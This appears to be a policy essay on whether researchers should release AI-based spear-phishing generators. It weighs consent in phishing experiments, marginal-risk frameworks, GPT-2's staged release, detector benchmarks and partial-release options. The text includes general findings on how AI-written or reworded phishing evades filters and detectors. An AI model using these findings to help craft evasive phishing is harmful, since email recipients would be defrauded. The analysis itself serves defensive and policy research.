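The researchers also explain that participants couldn't withdraw afterwards because the click records were anonymous, so they couldn't tell which result to delete. The personnel council had required anonymity so that the university couldn't punish anyone for clicking. The researchers present the arrangement as a compromise for their particular setting and warn against treating it as a template.

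However, the researchers could have kept clicks anonymous and still let employees decline personalized phishing in advance and receive a generic email instead. They would have needed only a list of names, with no record of who clicked. But the offer would have warned everyone about personalized phishing, and the people who declined might have been the most cautious, so removing them from the spear-phishing groups could have raised the measured click rate.

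Francia and colleagues did not need to deceive participants, because their survey was openly about phishing. Participants could leave without penalty, and the researchers considered a debriefing unnecessary.

Even this study, which had the fullest consent, used information about people who hadn't consented. Each participant supplied a coworker's first name and a description of a shared project, which the survey sent to OpenAI's model. The researchers asked for nothing confidential and treated the coworkers' names as personal information that needed extra protection. But they acknowledge that OpenAI may have kept the data for up to 30 days. They also have no record that anyone or anything screened the emails before participants saw them, so participants had less protection against an offensive email than people in the study that obtained no consent.

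### Approval of an experiment doesn't cover release

Ethics boards mainly consider the people who take part in a study. Under the US federal rules for research on human subjects, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as risks of the research. A board can therefore approve a phishing experiment without deciding whether the researchers should publish the generator.

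The researchers' accounts reflect this division. Heiding and colleagues write that the board checked whether including people was ethical and whether the study used more personal information than necessary. In a separate statement, they explain the decision to withhold the code and describe it as their own. Czybik and colleagues list several approvals concerning privacy, security and working conditions, then likewise attribute their decision to their own assessment.

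Chen and colleagues worked with existing papers and datasets, so they had no participants to protect, but they still had to decide which phishing samples were too dangerous to publish. Researchers who treat participants well also aren't necessarily cautious about release. Francia and colleagues told their participants the most and printed their prompt, while Heiding and colleagues deceived theirs and withheld both the prompt and the code.

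Someone who obtained the generator's code could use it without many of the protections that made these experiments acceptable. At TU Braunschweig, for example, people read the personalized emails before sending them, every link led to a harmless page with security advice, and nobody recorded who had clicked. A board that approved the experiment because of these protections would have learned little about the risk of other people using the code.

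An ethics analysis can also omit the people most at risk from a release. Francia and colleagues list their participants, the organizations and coworkers mentioned in the survey, and their service providers as the main stakeholders. They add potential attackers, who might misuse the findings, but not the people those attackers might target. Czybik and colleagues include society as a whole, but under that heading they describe only the benefits of greater awareness and discuss misuse separately.

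## Arguments for and against publishing a generator

Researchers who withhold phishing generators and those who publish them mostly agree that the tools can help both attackers and defenders, but they disagree about which group would gain more from a public copy. Many of their arguments date from 2019, when OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2, and draw on older debates in computer security about publishing software flaws.

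### The case for release

Other researchers can't fully check a click rate without the system that wrote the messages. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* makes a similar point about published experiments that relied on AI models, which companies regularly retire. But code is only a small part of repeating a click experiment. A team also needs recipients, ethical approval and the cooperation of whoever runs the email system. Anyone who can arrange all that could probably also pass vetting, so controlled access would meet most of this need.

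A second argument for publishing is that defenders can use a generator to build better detectors. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, relied partly on this argument. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that the team believed attackers could easily build their own model, that knowing about an attack helps defenders prepare, and that secrecy is a poor defense. The team published its code, at first shared the larger models only with researchers who emailed to ask, and released them to everyone several months later. However, defenders can train a detector on generated messages without the program that wrote them, so this argument supports releasing messages more than it supports releasing code.

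Organizations could also use a generator for realistic training. Czybik and colleagues recommend that awareness programs cover personalized phishing, and Heiding and colleagues suggest tailoring lessons to the tricks each employee is most likely to fall for. The benefit is uncertain. Czybik and colleagues cite three studies in which phishing training helped and three in which it had limited effect. A training company could also sell tailored exercises to verified customers without publishing its code.

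Finally, a working demonstration may persuade people who ignore predictions. Czybik and colleagues argue that greater awareness outweighs the risk of misuse, but they use this argument to justify publishing their results, not their code. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a warning adds little when a technology has one obvious misuse that defenders already know about. AI-written phishing now fits that description, since the NCSC warned about it in January 2024.

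### The case against release

Czybik and colleagues withheld their code because a public generator gives criminals a finished tool. The counterargument is that criminals can build their own, but its strength depends on how long that would take them.

A finished tool also lowers the skill an attacker needs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, warned that easy-to-use interfaces can enable misuse by people who otherwise couldn't manage it. An unskilled attacker with a generator would still need a fake website and a way to turn passwords into money, but may be able to buy much of this, since services such as Tycoon2FA have sold criminals tools for stealing logins.

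Another objection draws on Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change than software. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically, but companies can't easily stop employees from trusting a familiar voice, and a university can't tell its researchers to ignore every stranger who writes about their work.

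However, organizations can limit the damage after someone clicks. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login and restricting what each account can reach. These measures weaken the objection because they work even if recipients never get better at spotting phishing. They also weaken the case for release, since organizations can adopt them without a phishing generator.

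### When publication helps defenders more

One way to weigh these arguments is to ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, whether publishing research would do more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it. They deliberately leave out the general benefits of open science, so the answer is only one part of the decision whether to publish.

The arguments for and against publishing a generator start with what attackers could discover themselves or get from other attackers without it. Anyone planning a phishing campaign can already get fluent text from a chatbot and download capable models, so a released generator would mainly save them the work of assembling and testing the parts. The benefit to defenders also depends on what they already have. Large email providers can build their own generators and already see real attacks, so they would gain less from a release than university researchers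 or small security companies.

The next factor is how well each side can use the material. Shevlane and Dafoe expect the biggest effect on people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the research but not to produce it themselves. Within this zone, a new idea helps skilled attackers most, while working code helps those who couldn't turn the idea into a program.

Defenders may be slower than attackers to benefit. Heiding and colleagues note that an organization must change its systems and policies and win its users' trust before it can rely on AI to detect phishing. An attacker faces none of these obstacles and can test and improve messages quickly.

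The last factor is whether an effective defense exists and can spread easily. An email provider can update a filter for all its customers at once, but training has to reach each employee. Publication also helps defenders only if their defense depends on the published knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter. Likewise, the code of a phishing generator doesn't help a company add a second login check, though messages from the generator might help it improve a filter.

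Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. A phishing generator seems to be one of those cases, because the best defenses don't depend on having it. But they wrote before modern chatbots existed. Attackers already have much more to work with now, so a release today would probably do less harm than a comparable one in 2020.

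### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* provides a more detailed test, a six-step framework for models that anyone can download. The paper applies it to seven studies of different kinds of misuse, including Hazell's study of spear phishing.

| Step | What an analysis should establish | Assessment of Hazell's study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the technology, and how | Clear: low-skilled attackers who leave the writing to a model |
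| Existing risk | How much harm happens without it | Partial: examples of successful scams, but no estimate of their overall impact |
| Existing defenses | How well current protections work | Missing: little analysis of their effectiveness |
| Marginal risk | What the technology adds to the existing risk, given those defenses | Missing: no analysis of whether open models help attackers get past them |
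| Ease of defense | Whether defenders can adapt | Partial: proposes AI-based defenses and rules for models, but doesn't establish whether new defenses are needed |
| Assumptions | What the analysis takes for granted | Missing: doesn't consider, for example, that writing might already be cheap without AI |

Hazell's study wasn't unusual, since six of the seven analyses were incomplete.

We can apply the same steps to the code that Czybik and colleagues withheld, counting existing open models as part of what attackers already have. The threat is an outsider who uses models on private hardware to target many employees of one institution. For the existing risk, Czybik and colleagues cite a report by the security company Barracuda Networks, in which spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If those figures are roughly right, even a modest increase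 in spear phishing could matter.

The evidence on existing defenses is mixed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* cites protections that already deal with AI-written spear phishing, such as email and operating-system filters. But the filter at TU Braunschweig flagged only one of 3,949 test emails, so this view looks too optimistic, at least for filters that judge the text. The experiment didn't test what would happen after a click.

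The published evidence is weakest on marginal risk. In the experiment, tailored emails probably got more clicks than generic ones, but that result measures the effect of tailoring, not of releasing the code. The effect of release depends on how many criminals would use the code and couldn't soon build something similar, and nobody has estimated that number.

Defenders might adapt fairly easily to criminals who ran the code unchanged. Czybik and colleagues note that the sender names in their campaign could have been a reliable signal for filtering. More careful attackers would be harder to stop. The added risk from releasing the code depends mostly on how much skill it takes to rebuild the system, and the researchers' statements on this conflict. Like Hazell's analysis, theirs therefore doesn't establish whether releasing the code would add much risk.

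The framework's creators acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh the risks of a release against the benefits, and that it can't account for misuses nobody has thought of.

Marginal-risk analysis, which compares a release with what is already available, also conflicts with part of Shevlane and Dafoe's account. They don't think researchers should excuse a publication because it adds only a little to earlier work, or because someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten teams each publish a tenth of a generator, each adds little, but together they release the whole system.

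A reasonable compromise, when judging how much a new generator would add to what attackers can already do, is to count tools that are already public, because nobody can recall them, but not tools that other teams might release. Those teams may be justifying their own releases by assuming that someone else will publish anyway.

### How long withholding delays an attacker

Heiding and colleagues estimate that their tool took 260 hours to develop, or six and a half weeks at 40 hours a week. This is the best available figure for how long withholding a generator would delay an attacker. If a coding agent did 90% of the work (a hypothetical figure), a person would need 26 hours, or less than a week. Someone who had read the paper would also know which approach worked and could avoid some of the trial and error.

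So withholding the code probably delays a competent programmer by days or weeks, not years. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable attackers. In an invented example, 100 criminals would all use a free generator. Without it, 90 could build their own in a week and the other ten would need a year.

| Group | Criminals | Weeks saved by each | Total weeks saved |
|---|---|---|---|
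| Can build it quickly | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Can't build it quickly | 10 | 52 | 520 |

The ten less capable criminals account for 85% of the time saved. Releasing a generator can therefore be harmful even if most attackers could easily rebuild it.

Coding agents are probably shrinking this less capable group. Someone who can get an agent to install and run a complicated program may soon be able to get one to write it, although a commercial agent might refuse. Withholding code therefore probably protects people less each year, but nobody has measured the decline. Researchers could do so by timing programmers of different abilities as they rebuild a published system in a closed environment, using invented recipients.

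### Whether released messages improve detectors

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on how well detectors work on messages from different generators. They tested ten phishing detectors, five academic and five industrial, on public collections of human-written and AI-written messages. They ran each detector as released, without further training.

The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one that is no better than guessing. A detector that labels everything as phishing catches all the phishing but still scores about 0.

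Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on the AI-written collections. SecureNet, the best on human-written messages, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The exception, Email Agent, rose from 0.22 to 0.27, which is still poor. Chen and colleagues caution that the collections differed in other ways, so AI authorship may not explain the whole drop.

A more controlled test kept the prompts and procedure the same and changed only the model that wrote the messages. The table shows the MCC for three of the better detectors.

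| Model that wrote the messages | SecureNet | ScamLLM | PhishingV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Gemini | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Claude | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Llama | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Ministral | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

SecureNet did well on messages from Llama and Ministral but poorly on the others. PhishingV3 was steady on messages from five models and almost useless on those from the sixth. On DeepSeek's messages, SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing, while another detector, XGBoost, caught 87.8%. But XGBoost's MCC was only 0.20, which suggests it also flagged many harmless messages.

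Rewording phishing messages had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues reworded the same 1,600 messages in three ways, and ScamLLM scored 0.57 on one version and 0.01 on another. Good performance on one generator or rewriting method therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on another.

These results weaken the claim that releasing one generator would greatly help defenders, since a detector trained on its messages might fail on another generator's. Training on released messages might still help, but the benchmark didn't measure how much, because none of the detectors received extra training on the new messages.

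Earlier work suggests that varied training data help detectors. OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text became more reliable after training on text produced with a range of settings. In the Grover study, some articles were hard for the detector to recognize until it had trained on many examples like them. Defenders therefore need messages from many generators, which they can get from a shared collection without anyone publishing a complete phishing system.

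Defenders may not need a generator's messages to train a detector. In Heiding and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly with no false alarms, although nobody had trained it specifically on their generator's messages. But only 18 of the emails were genuine, so a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine email would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of them.

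### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, because it was concerned that people might use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse. It released the other three in order of size, in May, August and November. In May it also published outputs from all four, partly so that others could train detectors. Four research organizations studied the larger models early, under legal agreements or through a secure interface.

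OpenAI decided to release the largest version of GPT-2 partly on the basis of a measure similar to a realism score. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The largest version averaged 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August and 6.07 for the one released in May. OpenAI wrote that the small increase over the August version made it more inclined to release the largest one.

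Looking only at the final step repeats the moving-baseline problem, because that step added 0.19 points while the total increase since May was 0.84. The score also measured whether people found the text credible, not what anyone could do with it.

During the nine months, OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse. It saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no code or working attacks. Solaiman and colleagues report that these people seemed to have little technical knowledge, and that the discussions had declined by mid-May. They acknowledge that states and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe.

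The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented any, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be useful to criminals. Solaiman and colleagues noted that getting consistently convincing template messages from it was still difficult without significant human oversight. That isn't true of current models, so GPT-2's history is poor evidence that a generator would be safe to release today.

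The delay in releasing GPT-2 also didn't keep the technology secret. Before the delay ended, two master's students at Brown University had built and published a similar model, partly to show that an attacker could do the same. A student at the Technical University of Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers.

Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, because motivated people could replicate the rest. In August 2019, OpenAI still considered staged release, combined with sharing models with partners, a likely foundation for responsible publication. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

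Four years later, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reported that staged release had sparked debate but was still recommended by some. It said the time between stages could be used to watch for malicious use and study potential harms, but had no standard length. For phishing, a delay is hard to justify unless someone plans to do that monitoring or research, since no software company can fix the underlying weakness in the meantime.

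### Options between release and secrecy

Researchers can publish some parts of a generator without publishing the rest. The options below differ in how they would help a researcher repeat the study and how they would help an attacker.

| Option | What a replicator gets | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results | Figures to compare with a new experiment | Confirmation that an approach works |
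| Sample messages | Material for ratings and detector tests | Templates, and perhaps personal details |
| Prompts without code | The writing step, ready to try on newer models | The same step, with less trial and error |
| Delayed release | The full system, later | The full system, later |
| Controlled access | The full system, after a review | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |

Aggregate results are the easiest to justify publishing. Counts of messages sent, delivered and clicked for each group let readers check the main conclusions and give an attacker almost no practical help. The ratios for TU Braunschweig could be recalculated only because the researchers published such counts.

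Sample messages are useful for testing detectors, but a handful from one system isn't enough to train a detector that works on messages from other systems. Prompts are more useful for replication, because another team can reuse them to test whether newer models do better. But they also save attackers some of the work of writing their own.

Delaying publication suits phishing generators better than many other releases. After a year or two, attackers will probably have better tools, so an old generator will add less to what they can do, but researchers who want to measure progress will need the old system. Delay works best for generators built on downloadable models, because a company may have retired a commercial model by then.

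Controlled access offers the most to replicators while giving attackers nothing directly, but it can fail completely if the material leaks, because nobody can take back a leaked copy. Meta shared its first LLaMA models in 2023 with researchers who filled in a form and accepted a license, and the models leaked quickly. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it online. The risk is probably lower for a phishing generator shared with a few laboratories, because far fewer people would want one team's phishing code than wanted those models.

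For most generators, the best choice is probably to publish aggregate results immediately, offer the code to vetted researchers, and set a date to reconsider a wider release. The vetting needs to be open to anti-phishing companies as well as universities, or it will exclude many of the people the research is supposed to help.

### Large uplift and easy rebuilding

Papers on phishing generators often claim both that the generator greatly increases what attackers can achieve and that attackers could easily rebuild it. The first claim, if true, gives researchers a stronger reason to withhold the generator, but withholding it achieves less if the second is also true. Czybik and colleagues make both claims, reporting that their system almost triples the click rate and calling its workflow straightforward to implement.

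Both claims can be true because they use different baselines. The first compares an attacker who has the system with one who sends generic phishing. The second compares an attacker who downloads the system with one who builds something similar. Only the second comparison concerns the effect of releasing it. For one attacker, that effect is roughly:

harm added by release = extra harm per week of use × weeks gained by not having to build it

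Suppose a generator lets a criminal steal an extra $1,000 a week. If the criminal would need six weeks to build it, releasing it adds $6,000 in losses. If a coding agent cuts the building time to half a week, releasing it adds only $500, although the generator is just as effective. A generator that caused twice the extra weekly losses but took a quarter as long to build would add half as much in losses when released.

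The first term also depends on a fair baseline. If attackers already write as well as the human experts in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, the reason to withhold that tool from them is that it would save them time, not that it would make their messages more convincing. A researcher who cites the gap between AI-written emails and recycled spam to justify secrecy would overstate the danger as much as someone who cites it to show how much AI helps attackers.
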